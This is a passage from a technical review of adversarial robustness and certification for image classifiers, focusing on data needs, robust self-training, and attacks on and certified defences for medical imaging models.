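The Gaussian model fixes the data distribution and allows any classifier. Learning theory often instead fixes a class of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and allows any distribution. It measures the richness of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that members of the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner can get close to the accuracy of the best classifier in the class by choosing the one with the fewest training errors, and the number of examples it needs does not depend on the distribution.

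Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that any class with finite VC dimension can also be learned robustly, whatever perturbations the attacker may use. However, the learner may have to output a classifier from outside the class.

A simplified version of their construction shows why. There are 300 positive inputs, each surrounded by a ball of allowed perturbations, and the balls do not overlap. Every classifier in the class answers "positive" everywhere except at one hidden point in each of 100 balls, and no two classifiers share a hidden point. The data consist of 200 of the inputs, chosen so that one classifier in the class is robust on all of them.

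A learner that has seen 100 of these inputs must pick a classifier whose 100 faulty balls lie among the 200 it has not seen. Half of those 200 balls belong to the data, so on average 50 of the classifier's faulty balls do too, for a robust error of 25%. A majority vote of any three classifiers in the class is never wrong, because at most one of them errs at any point, but the vote is not itself in the class. Montasser and colleagues join larger and larger versions of this example into a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no learner restricted to the class can learn robustly from any number of examples.

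Their general method also uses a vote, among robust classifiers trained on small subsets of the data. The number of examples they prove sufficient can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, but for linear classifiers it grows roughly with the square of that dimension. With 3,072 inputs and a robust error of 1%, that means about 900 million examples, leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound is so high partly because it has to hold for the worst possible data.

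Ordinary adversarial training picks a single network with a low worst-case loss on the training set, so in principle it could fail in the same way. Nothing suggests that image networks resemble the class with hidden points, but the theorem makes a poor result from one trained network weak evidence that there is too little data.

### When robust training hurts accuracy only for lack of data

A shortage of data can also create a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness where none need exist. The tradeoffs from unequal noise and unequal classes persist even with unlimited data. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues study a case where one function is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet training on extra inputs with correct labels makes the learned model less accurate.

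The paper's smallest example is a linear function of three features. Suppose the true coefficients of the first two features are 1 and 0. The only training example has zeros for both features, so it determines only the third coefficient. Many training methods in effect favor small coefficients, and such a method sets the first two to 0.

Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct value of 1, shows only that the first two coefficients add up to 1. The smallest pair that fits is 0.5 and 0.5, which makes the first coefficient more accurate and the second less accurate. The squared error therefore rises if the second feature varies much more than the first. With variances of 1 and 10, it rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

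Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled inputs, and in an underdetermined problem these can move the solution further from the correct one. One more suitable example would let the learner determine all three coefficients, which would remove the harm. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of standard accuracy from robust training shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had found that robust networks fell further behind standard ones as training sets grew. Both findings can be right, since the loss might grow at first and shrink later, but neither shows how large it would be with unlimited data.

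The remedy is robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a robust classifier on both sets.

In the linear example, the robust learner still has to fit the two labelled inputs, so its first two coefficients must add up to 1. Among these pairs, it now chooses the one whose predictions on unlabelled data are closest to those of the ordinary classifier. The solution is 10/11 and 1/11, with a squared error of only 0.09. The second feature varies a lot in the unlabelled data, so the learner gives it a small coefficient.

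Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression, robust self-training never increases standard error and its robust error is as low as its standard error. The proof covers only that setting, but in experiments with neural networks on CIFAR-10, the method improved both standard and robust accuracy over adversarial training at every size of labelled set, and it helped most when labels were few. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), found that the method removed most of the tradeoff for a curve-fitting problem where the true function is a staircase.

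### Why images without labels can help

Unlabelled images help because a classifier needs far fewer examples to be accurate than to be robust. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 values, one labelled image gives a classifier that is right about 99.99% of the time. That classifier can label another 13 unlabelled images almost without error, and averaging all 14 gives a robust classifier.

In 2019, Carmon and colleagues were among several groups who introduced robust self-training, in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Two other 2019 papers, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, support the idea with theory and experiments. *Are Labels Required* proves that in a simple statistical model, unlabelled examples are as good as labelled ones up to a constant factor.

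It also tested this on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images. Adding the remaining images without their labels raised robust accuracy by 21.7%, more than 95% of the improvement from adding them with labels. Adding unsorted pictures from the web raised the best robust accuracy of the time by 4%, so the extra images do not have to be carefully selected.

These results depend on the first classifier being fairly accurate, since the second will learn any systematic errors it makes.

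### What generated images and larger networks have added

Recent systems often replace collected images with generated ones. A diffusion model learns from the training set and then produces as many new labelled images as the designer wants. Hu and colleagues report LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10 with and without generated images. The table shows certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii.

| Radius | 64 million parameters, no extra images | 256 million, no extra images | 256 million, with generated images |
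|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard accuracy) | 81.5% | 85.0% | 88.2% |
| 0.14 | 71.2% | 73.2% | 79.2% |
| 0.28 | 59.2% | 58.8% | 68.0% |
| 0.42 | 45.9% | 43.3% | 54.9% |

Without extra images, the larger network does better at small radii and worse at large ones. Hu and colleagues see the same problem as they scale further, and attribute it to overfitting on a small dataset. Generated images solve it, adding 11.6 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.42 but only 3.2 points of standard accuracy.

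*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) found that larger networks and longer training could raise certified accuracy further when generated images were available. It varied model size only for ℓ2, because enlarging the networks certified for ℓ∞ took too much computation.

The benefit of generated images is a little surprising, because a generator trained only on the original training set cannot add information that the set lacks. The gains suggest that robust training makes poor use of its images, and that a generator extracts some of the information that training misses. If so, generated images cannot make up for a kind of tumour that is missing from the original collection.

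Adding training data brings quickly diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10, in which doubling the training set added about 5% of certified accuracy. If that pattern holds, each further gain of the same size takes twice as many additional images as the last.

The same survey describes a CIFAR-10 network without certificates that reached 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The developers' scaling law predicts that accuracy will plateau at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many. Extrapolating this far gives an unreliable forecast, but it indicates that scaling up the current method will not be enough to reach 90%.

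Certified training at the largest sizes takes far less compute than that. LipNeXt's two-billion-parameter network takes 17.8 minutes per pass over ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 processors. Its accuracy was still rising with network width on ImageNet, which has over a million images, but on CIFAR-10 the smaller dataset had become the limit. Most hospitals are likely to be limited by their number of images too.

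### How large are medical datasets?

The total number of images can be misleading because diseases are rare. ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. EyePACS supplied retinal photographs for a 2015 competition on diabetic eye disease. HAM10000 contains photographs of skin lesions, and CAMELYON16 contains microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. The table includes CIFAR-10 for comparison.

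| Collection | Images | Rarer class | Images in that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | hernia | 227 |
| EyePACS, training set | 35,126 | most severe grade of disease | 708 |
| HAM10000 | 10,015 | melanoma | 1,113 |
| CAMELYON16, training set | 270 slides | slides with cancer | 110 |
| CIFAR-10, training set | 50,000 | each of ten classes | 5,000 |

CheXpert, with 224,316 X-rays, is more than four times the size of CIFAR-10. But the rarer classes in the four medical collections above are all much smaller than a CIFAR-10 class, and CIFAR-10 is already too small for the larger certified networks. The images are also not independent, since many patients in ChestX-ray14 had several X-rays. A pathology slide can yield thousands of small patches, but patches from one patient share the same tumour, stain and scanner.

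Schmidt and colleagues' model hides the problem of rare classes. Its two class centres are mirror images, so an example of either class is equally informative about both. Healthy and diseased tissue have no such symmetry. If a learner has to estimate the two centres separately, from n₁ and n₂ examples, the noise in the difference between them is proportional to

1/n₁ + 1/n₂.

HAM10000 has 1,113 images of melanomas and 6,705 of ordinary moles. By this formula, it is equivalent to a balanced dataset with 1,909 images of each. Even with unlimited images of ordinary moles, that number would rise only to 2,226, because the melanomas would account for all the remaining noise. Collecting more images of ordinary moles therefore soon stops helping, even though it makes the dataset much larger.

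### Can unlabelled scans or pretraining fill the gap?

Hospitals have many scans without research labels that could be used for robust self-training, but disease is rare in screening archives, whereas CIFAR-10 has classes of equal size. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 unlabelled scans (0.5%) show the disease, and that the first classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It would label 450 of the diseased scans correctly but also label 9,950 healthy scans as diseased. About 96% of the "diseased" labels would then be wrong, and a robust classifier trained on them would learn to raise false alarms.

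A developer could keep only the most confident labels, but these would tend to be the obvious cases, which teach the classifier least. The developer could instead use the unlabelled scans only to train for stability, through the label-free term of the TRADES loss. This avoids the false labels, but it does not teach the network what a tumour looks like.

Diffusion-denoised smoothing is a more promising way to use the archive, because its denoiser can train on scans without a diagnosis and only the classifier that follows needs labelled ones. But if the archive has few diseased scans, the denoiser might learn to remove rare abnormalities along with the noise.

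Pretraining on everyday photographs supplies some of the prior knowledge that the learner in the Gaussian model lacks. Unlike LipNeXt, the best smoothed ImageNet classifiers had this pretraining, but they also used a different method, so the effect of pretraining is unclear.

More data of this kind may add little robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, using ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2%, while making the model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. The attacks were random noise, masks, style changes and similar disturbances, so the result is better evidence about accidental disturbances than about worst-case perturbations.

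All of these experiments used everyday photographs, where robust features such as outlines and large shapes are very useful for classification. A network pretrained on them may already recognise the outline of a lung, but it has not been trained to tell a harmless speck of calcium from an early cancer. To learn faint signs like these, the robust classifier still depends mainly on the few hundred or few thousand labelled scans that show disease.

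## What has been certified on medical images, and against which dangers?

Developers have few diseased scans for training, so they need to know which dangers a certificate would protect patients against. Researchers have studied deliberate attacks most. But differences in scanners, file formats and patient position also change images, and a proof about small pixel changes may not cover these differences.

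### Attacks on medical classifiers

Finlayson and Kohane's 2018 attacks reduced classifiers for skin, eye and chest images to zero accuracy. Ma and colleagues (2021) found medical images significantly more vulnerable than everyday ones. According to a summary in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025), they suggested that this is because medical images contain a lot of fine, complex texture and because developers borrow networks that were designed for everyday photographs and may be too large for medical tasks.

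Ordinary networks fail under attack on both medical and everyday images. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, attacked ordinary networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Accuracy fell below 2% on four collections of everyday pictures and to 0.4% on microscope images of tissue. After training that included attacked images, the tissue classifier kept 83.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 76.0% for the best of the four everyday-picture classifiers. The tissue task is easier because it has only two classes (tumour or no tumour), but it is clearly possible to defend medical images.

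Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, attacked classifiers for chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one (0.5 is chance). An attacker with full access to the classifier and the correct label reduced AUC to 0.00 on all three datasets at every radius tested, so practically every healthy image scored above every diseased one. One of these radii was 2/255 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is a single brightness step on the usual 0–255 scale.

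Their other attacks go through the tokenizer, a network that converts an image into a sequence of codes that a larger model takes as input. One of these attacks uses only the tokenizer's public weights, without the correct label or the larger model, to shift the image's internal features as far as possible. The researchers tested it on LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images, with changes of up to four brightness steps. Only 1% of the model's answers stayed correct. It classified a healthy retina as having advanced diabetic disease and a malignant skin lesion as benign.

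A control attack changed nearly all the codes but moved the features only about half as far, and 98% of the answers survived. The harm seems to come from how far the features move, which a Lipschitz bound limits. Loughzali and colleagues also tested six defences, none of which repaired every failure. The only one with a formal guarantee adds noise to the features and takes a vote, so its guarantee applies to changes in the features. Extending it to the image would require a bound on how much the tokenizer amplifies a change in the pixels.

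Keeping a model's weights secret does not prevent attacks. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* describes an attacker who can only submit images and read the score for each possible answer. On multiple-choice medical questions, this attacker changed more than 40% of the originally correct answers, including answers from the medical model MedGemma.

| Experiment | What the attacker needs | Result |
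|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and Kohane, direct | the classifier's weights | 0% accuracy |
| Finlayson and Kohane, transferred | a separately trained copy | 0.01% to 37.9% accuracy |
| Loughzali and colleagues, direct | the classifier's weights and the correct label | AUC of 0.00 |
| Loughzali and colleagues, label-free | the public weights of one component | 1% of answers still correct |
| *Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* | repeated queries that return scores | over 40% of correct answers changed |

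The most obvious motive for an attack is money. If an insurer pays for a treatment only when a program finds disease in the scan, a clinic could profit by altering scans of healthy patients. A company testing a drug could alter the scans taken after treatment so that tumours seem to shrink.

In both cases the attacker handles the image before the program reads it, and could more easily submit another patient's scan instead. An invisible perturbation is worth the extra effort mainly when a person might also check the image, because the altered scan still looks like the right patient's and shows nothing unusual. All the attacks in the table were experiments, so they show what an attacker could do, but not how often anyone attacks a classifier in clinical use.

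### Certified classification of tissue and chest images

*PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) certified medical vision-language models, which classify an image by finding the sentence that fits it best. These models classify poorly under the noise that randomized smoothing requires. PLIP, a model for microscope images, had a standard accuracy of 56.6% on nine types of colon tissue at the lowest noise levels. At the noise level needed for a radius of 1 or more, its standard accuracy and its certified accuracy at every radius up to 1.5 were both 11.0%, a pattern that a classifier giving every image the same label would also produce.

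PromptSmooth leaves the model unchanged and replaces some of the words in each sentence with learned vectors, called prompts. The few-shot version learns these prompts once, from 16 noisy labelled images per class. The full version then adjusts them for every test image, without using its label, so that the model's answers on 100 noisy copies of the image become more confident and more consistent.

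The table gives certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii, with standard accuracy in brackets. The images are in colour and measure 224 by 224 pixels. Each result comes from 500 test images, with 10,000 votes per image and a failure probability of 0.001. Standard accuracy varies along a row because the researchers chose the best noise level for each radius.

| Task | Method | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.5 |
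|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue, 9 classes | Diffusion-denoised smoothing | 57.0% (58.0%) | 34.0% (53.0%) | 16.0% (53.0%) |
| Colon tissue, 9 classes | PromptSmooth, few-shot | 78.2% (81.2%) | 35.6% (75.6%) | 17.6% (50.4%) |
| Colon tissue, 9 classes | PromptSmooth, full | 81.8% (82.0%) | 73.2% (76.6%) | 45.6% (54.0%) |
| COVID on X-rays, 2 classes | PromptSmooth, few-shot | 58.0% (66.8%) | 42.8% (52.0%) | – |
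| COVID on X-rays, 2 classes | PromptSmooth, full | 69.0% (69.4%) | 52.6% (53.0%) | – |
| Pneumonia on X-rays, 3 classes | PromptSmooth, few-shot | 34.4% (41.4%) | 23.6% (34.0%) | – |
| Pneumonia on X-rays, 3 classes | PromptSmooth, full | 40.8% (42.4%) | 32.0% (34.6%) | – |

The full version's certificates probably do not hold as stated, although its results look remarkable. The smoothing theorem assumes that the same base classifier classifies both the original image and the altered one. Here the base classifier includes the prompts, which would change if the image were altered, so the certificate covers a classifier that the program would no longer be using. Sun and colleagues faced the same problem when they chose the noise level separately for each image, and solved it by certifying that choice as well, which PromptSmooth does not do.

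Adjusting the prompts for each image also pushes the votes towards unanimity, whether or not the answer is right. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.75 requires at least 99.87% of the votes. On colon tissue, 96% of the full version's correct answers reached that radius, compared with 47% for the few-shot version.

The theorem applies to the few-shot version because its prompts stay fixed. On colon tissue, this version is 21 points better than diffusion-denoised smoothing at radius 0.1, but hardly better at radius 1.5. Changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by one brightness step produces an ℓ2 change of 1.52. The few-shot version can therefore certify a correct answer for fewer than one in five tissue images against attacks as small as the one-step attack of Loughzali and colleagues.

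At radius 0.75, some of the chest X-ray results are worse than those of a classifier that ignores the image and always predicts the most common class. Such a classifier has a certified accuracy of at least 50% at every radius with two classes, and at least 33.3% with three, because the most common class makes up at least that share of the test set. The few-shot version falls below these minimums on both tasks, and the full version does so on pneumonia.

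*Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar, 2025) extends the method to the part of the model that processes the image and reports significantly higher certified accuracy. One of its two variants also adapts the model to each test image, so the same objection applies unless the certificate covers the adaptation.

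### Certified outlines of organs

Laousy, Araujo and colleagues certified programs that outline organs instead of naming a disease (*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation*, 2023). These programs classify every pixel, for example as lung or background, so smoothing needs a separate vote for each one.

The method uses diffusion-denoised smoothing with 100 noisy copies of each X-ray. A pixel is certified if the votes show, with enough confidence, that its most common label has a true vote share above 75%. Because Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.67, the radius is always 0.67σ. A 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixels, so a failure probability of 0.001 for each would allow about 262 false certificates per image. The method therefore uses a stricter test that limits the chance of any false certificate in the whole image.

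The measure of quality is the Dice score, which is twice the area where the program's outline and the true one overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect outline scores 1. The table gives results for one network on JSRT, a collection of 247 chest X-rays, about 50 of which were used for testing.

| ℓ2 radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate or noise | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
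| 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The lungs and heart are still outlined well, even though the diffusion model was trained on everyday photographs. The clavicles, the smallest structures in the test, lose most of their outline at the largest radius. Laousy and colleagues suggest that the denoiser removes fine detail along with the noise. An early tumour is far smaller than a clavicle, so a program that looks for small tumours would probably miss them at an even lower noise level.

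The certified Dice score excludes pixels where the program abstains, so it is somewhat too high. Abstentions around the clavicles increased with the noise, and errors are also most likely at the edge of a structure. The results also depend heavily on the network. On another X-ray collection, the network in the table kept a certified Dice score of 0.90 for the lungs at radius 0.67, while DeepLabV2, a common alternative, fell to 0.04.

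All of these radii are tiny for images of this size. An ℓ2 change of 0.67, spread evenly over a 512 by 512 greyscale image, alters each pixel by about a third of one brightness step.

### What happens at a new hospital

Certified accuracy is usually measured on test images that resemble the training images, but a hospital may buy a classifier trained on other hospitals' images. Alhamoud and colleagues studied this situation with CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, by training on four hospitals and testing on the fifth. Their results under attack are for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

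| Training | Standard accuracy, known hospitals | Standard accuracy, new hospital | Under attack, known hospitals | Under attack, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 93.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| With attacked images | 95.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| TRADES | 93.6% | 90.5% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

At the new hospital, the second classifier's standard accuracy fell by 3.9 points and its accuracy under attack fell by 22.3 points. A buyer who checked only standard accuracy would have missed the larger drop.

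They also certified classifiers with randomized smoothing, using 100,000 votes per image. For comparison, they used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training the classifier on three styles and testing it on the fourth. The average certified radius fell by only about 6% on the unseen style. Certified accuracy against pixel changes fell four times as much at the new hospital as on PACS.

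Standard accuracy shows the opposite pattern. An ordinary network lost 14.5 points on an unseen PACS style, compared with 3.9 points at the new hospital. Visual similarity between two sets of images is also a poor guide to how well certified robustness carries over. By a standard measure, photographs were the PACS style least similar to the others, yet certified robustness carried over to them best.

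The certificates remain valid at the new hospital because smoothing's guarantee holds for each image separately. But fewer of the classifier's answers are both correct and certified at a large enough radius, and the hospital can find out how many only by testing the classifier on its own labelled scans.

### A bound on confidence that is not a proof

Many classifiers also report how confident they are, and a doctor may act on that number. In a well-calibrated classifier, answers given with 90% confidence, for example, are right 90% of the time. An attack can ruin calibration as well as accuracy. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) try to bound the damage for an existing classifier without retraining it.

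CalCErt sorts a set of labelled images into bins by confidence. In each bin it measures the calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy. For perturbations up to an ℓ2 radius R, it then gives the bound

worst calibration error = measured error + √(ln(2/α) / (2m)) + L × R.

The middle term allows for chance. In it, m is the number of images in the bin and α is the accepted probability of error, set to 0.05. L is meant to be the Lipschitz constant of the confidence. With 200 images, a measured error of 0.04, L = 1.5 and R = 0.1, the bound is 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.29.

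A valid certificate needs L to be the steepest slope anywhere in the ball, but CalCErt uses the slope at the unaltered image. Fillioux and colleagues describe this as an approximation.

Suppose a classifier gives a disease the probability 1/(1 + e^(−100t)), where t is the image's signed ℓ2 distance from the decision boundary, negative on the healthy side. At t = 0.08, the probability is 99.97% and the curve's slope is only 0.034. CalCErt would give 0.003 as the most that a change of length 0.1 to the image can alter the confidence. But such a change can move the image to t = −0.02, where the probability of disease is 12% and the classifier answers "healthy" with 88% confidence.

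Separately, the middle term is supposed to cover the difference between accuracy on the unaltered images and accuracy under attack, but its formula (Hoeffding's inequality) covers only sampling error. If a bin holds 200 diseased images like the one above, the bound is about 0.10, but the true calibration error under attack is 0.88 because every answer in the bin is wrong with 88% confidence.

The bound did much better in experiments than this example suggests. Fillioux and colleagues tested 11 tasks from MedMNIST, a benchmark of small medical images (28 by 28 pixels in its original form), against random noise and four attacks at radius 0.1. On the eight tasks where the test images resembled the calibration images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins, while two simpler methods succeeded in less than half. On the other three tasks, where the test images differed somewhat from the calibration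 images, the bound held in at most 93% of bins, and in only 23% for a ResNet-18, a widely used older network, under the strongest attack.

CalCErt failed in up to 10% of bins, which confirms that it provides an estimate, since a strict certificate would hold under every attack. Stronger attacks could only increase the number of failures. The estimate is also loose. For the two smaller networks in the main comparison, the bound differed from the measured calibration error by an average of 0.32 to 0.50, so a doctor who sees 90% confidence could have very little guarantee that the prediction is correct. Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step and note that it does not guarantee accuracy under attack.

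### How large are ordinary changes to a scan?

Most changes to medical images are not made by an attacker. Cullen and colleagues point out that the usual smoothing certificates cover additive perturbations, which add a small amount to each pixel. Any change to an image, including a rotation, can be written as an addition, but the amounts may be large.

The table gives calculated sizes for some simple changes to a 512 by 512 greyscale image, with brightness from 0 to 1.

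| Change | ℓ2 size | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the brightness to 256 levels | 0.6 | 0.002 |
| A bright spot of 3 by 3 pixels, 0.3 above its surroundings | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Compression with a typical error of 0.01 per pixel | 5.1 | above 0.01 |
| Raising a typical brightness of 0.5 by 5% | 12.8 | about 0.05 |
| Moving one full-height edge (0.2 to 0.8) sideways by one pixel | 13.6 | 0.6 |

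Of these, only rounding lies within the largest radius that Laousy and colleagues certified at this image size. Compression, contrast changes and tiny movements are far outside it. The classifier may still classify such images correctly, since smoothing with σ = 0.25 involves classifying noisy copies at an ℓ2 distance of about 128 from the original, and it often gets those right. But no proof covers these three changes, because the certificate has to allow for the worst change of a given length, which compression almost never produces.

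The bright spot could be a calcium deposit that signals early breast cancer. Its ℓ2 norm is about 14 times smaller than that of the harmless change in brightness. A certificate large enough to cover the brightness change would therefore also cover the spot, and the classifier would have to give the same answer with and without it. A classifier that certified a healthy image as healthy at radius 1 would miss that deposit wherever it appeared in the image.

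The conflict starts at an even smaller radius. The healthy image and its copy with the spot are 0.9 apart, so by the earlier argument about conflicting pairs, no classifier can be correct and robust on both at a radius of 0.45 or more. For tasks that depend on small lesions, a high certified specificity at a large ℓ2 radius is a warning sign.

The ℓ∞ norm separates these two changes correctly, since the brightness change alters a pixel by about 0.05 and the spot by 0.3. It does not help with movement, because shifting a sharp edge by even one pixel changes some pixels by 0.6.

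### Inserted lesions and generated changes

Some attackers add something that a doctor would also see. Loughzali and colleagues mention CT-GAN, a 2019 system that inserts signs of disease into three-dimensional scans or removes them. A classifier that reports an inserted tumour has classified the image correctly, and one certified to ignore such tumours would also miss real ones. Hospitals need a way to detect tampering, such as a digital signature that the scanner attaches to each image.

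Other attacks fall between a faint pixel pattern and a fake tumour. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) presents a method that alters X-rays with an image generator. The method adjusts the generator's text input until the classifier errs, while the generator keeps the result plausible as an X-ray. The method does not directly limit how much each pixel changes, so a certificate for a small radius gives no assurance against it.

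### Scanners, stains and uneven brightness

Imam and colleagues (2025) tested five medical vision-language models, the kind that PromptSmooth certifies, on five types of medical image. They found that realistic image corruption severely reduced the models' performance, even without an attacker.

Pathology laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners. Many programs now rely on foundation models, large networks that turn small tiles of a microscope slide into features. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) cites work showing that these features can be used to identify, with high accuracy, which medical centre an image came from. A program that uses the features can learn to associate a centre with a disease. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) concludes that, despite their size, these models remain fragile under realistic changes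 and at unfamiliar sites.

MRI scans have a bias field, a smooth drift in brightness across the image. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) puts the usual drift at 10% to 20%. In *Learning Brain Tumor Representation in 3D High-Resolution MR Images* (2024), a brain tumour classifier lost only a little accuracy on rotated scans but failed completely under a strong bias field.

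Worst-case pixel changes are a poor model of such problems. Testing on random corruptions is useful but gives no guarantee about corruptions the testers left out. It is possible to prove robustness to changes that can be described with a few numbers.

### Certificates for rotation and brightness

Randomized smoothing can certify rotations if the program votes over randomly rotated copies instead of noisy ones. Alhamoud and colleagues use a method of this kind called DeformRS. Suppose the program draws each angle evenly between −σ and σ, and class A gets a share p_A of the votes while its closest rival gets p_B. If someone first rotates the image by r degrees, the range of angles shifts by r. The old and new ranges then overlap except for a share r/(2σ) at the end. A can lose at most that share of the votes and the rival can gain at most that share, so A stays ahead as long as

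r < σ × (p_A − p_B).

With σ = 30 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certificate covers rotations of up to 24 degrees. Only a single angle is varied at random, so the guarantee does not shrink as the number of pixels grows. The same idea works for translation and scaling. Alhamoud and colleagues certified the tissue classifier against scaling too, and part of this robustness carried over to the new hospital.

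The proof treats a rotation as an exact change of angle, but a computer has to interpolate new pixel values from the old ones. Rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 15, and parts of the image may leave the frame. If a hospital receives an image that someone has already rotated, the guarantee therefore holds only approximately, unless the proof also bounds these errors. Turning the patient before a chest X-ray changes which ribs lie in front of a tumour, and no rotation of the flat image reproduces that.

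Bound propagation can certify robustness to changes in brightness. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) includes a benchmark for bias fields, in which 16 numbers describe a smooth brightness pattern. For each image, the designers add a new first layer to the network that takes these 16 numbers as input and outputs the image with that pattern applied. An ordinary verifier then checks whether any allowed combination of the 16 numbers changes the network's answer.

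In a version with two numbers, a and b, the program multiplies each pixel by 1 + a + bu, where u is the pixel's horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. If a and b can each vary by 0.06 in either direction, a pixel of brightness 0.5 at the right edge can take any value from 0.44 to 0.56. That is a change of up to about 15/255, much larger than the 2/255 and 8/255 in the usual ℓ∞ certificates. The verifier can cover it because the pixels can only change together, in a smooth pattern.

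The benchmark uses a limit of 0.06 for each number that describes the pattern, and allows five minutes of computing time per image. Because the limit applies to those numbers, it cannot be compared directly with the 10% to 20% drift in MRI scans. The images are CIFAR-10 photographs, not scans.

Certificates of this kind cover only the changes their designers specified. Separate guarantees for rotation and brightness do not cover a rotated scan with uneven brightness, because each proof holds only if nothing else changes. Developers can certify combinations of changes, but each added parameter gives the verifier more cases to check. No known small set of parameters describes everything a different scanner or stain does to an image.

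### From benchmark images to full-size scans

The certified images in these studies have at most 512 by 512 pixels, while a full-size mammogram has around 12 million. In a larger image, the same ℓ2 radius covers a smaller change per pixel, and a radius large enough to compensate is more likely to exceed the ℓ2 size of a small lesion. Covering a change of 2/255 in every pixel of a 4,000 by 3,000 image takes an ℓ2 radius of 27, but a mass of 50 by 50 pixels that is 0.5 brighter than its surroundings has an ℓ2 size of only 25. A smoothed classifier certified at radius 27 would give the same answer with and without this plainly visible mass.

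Reducing the mammogram to 224 by 224 pixels avoids the large radius but erases small deposits. A better option is to cut the full-size image into about 240 patches of 224 by 224 pixels and certify each separately. The program flags the patient if it flags any patch. Each patch has its own radius, so the certificates cover an attacker who alters every patch by up to its radius.

The two classes have different requirements under this design. A diseased image keeps its correct answer if at least one patch has a certified "diseased" answer, but a healthy image needs a certified "healthy" answer on all 240 patches. If each healthy patch has a 99% chance of being certified and the patches are independent, the whole image is certified only 9% of the time. The risk of a false certificate also grows with the number of patches. With a failure probability of 0.001 per patch, there is a 21% chance that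 at least one of the 240 certificates is false, so the program needs a stricter test and more votes.

Pathology slides are larger still, and programs for whole slides often combine the features of all the tiles in a second network instead of counting the predictions for individual tiles. Certificates for those predictions therefore do not carry over to the diagnosis. Even ordinary robustness tests have mostly covered only single tiles. *A Distributional Robustness Margin* includes four slide-level models, tested on prostate biopsies, but *HERO* (2026) notes that tests of whole-slide robustness on real clinical prediction tasks across institutions are still missing.

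## What accuracy does clinical use demand, and can a certified classifier meet it?

The accuracy a hospital needs from a certified classifier depends on how it will use the classifier, because regulators, health bodies and developers set different goals for each use of a test. They state these goals as a sensitivity and a specificity, and measure both on ordinary images rather than attacked ones.

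### The goals for IDx-DR

IDx-DR is a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. Staff at 10 primary care sites, none of whom had photographed eyes before, received four hours of training and enrolled 900 people with diabetes. Both the program and a group of expert readers reached a result for 819 of them.

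| | Correct answers | Estimate | 95% interval | Goal | Value the trial had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

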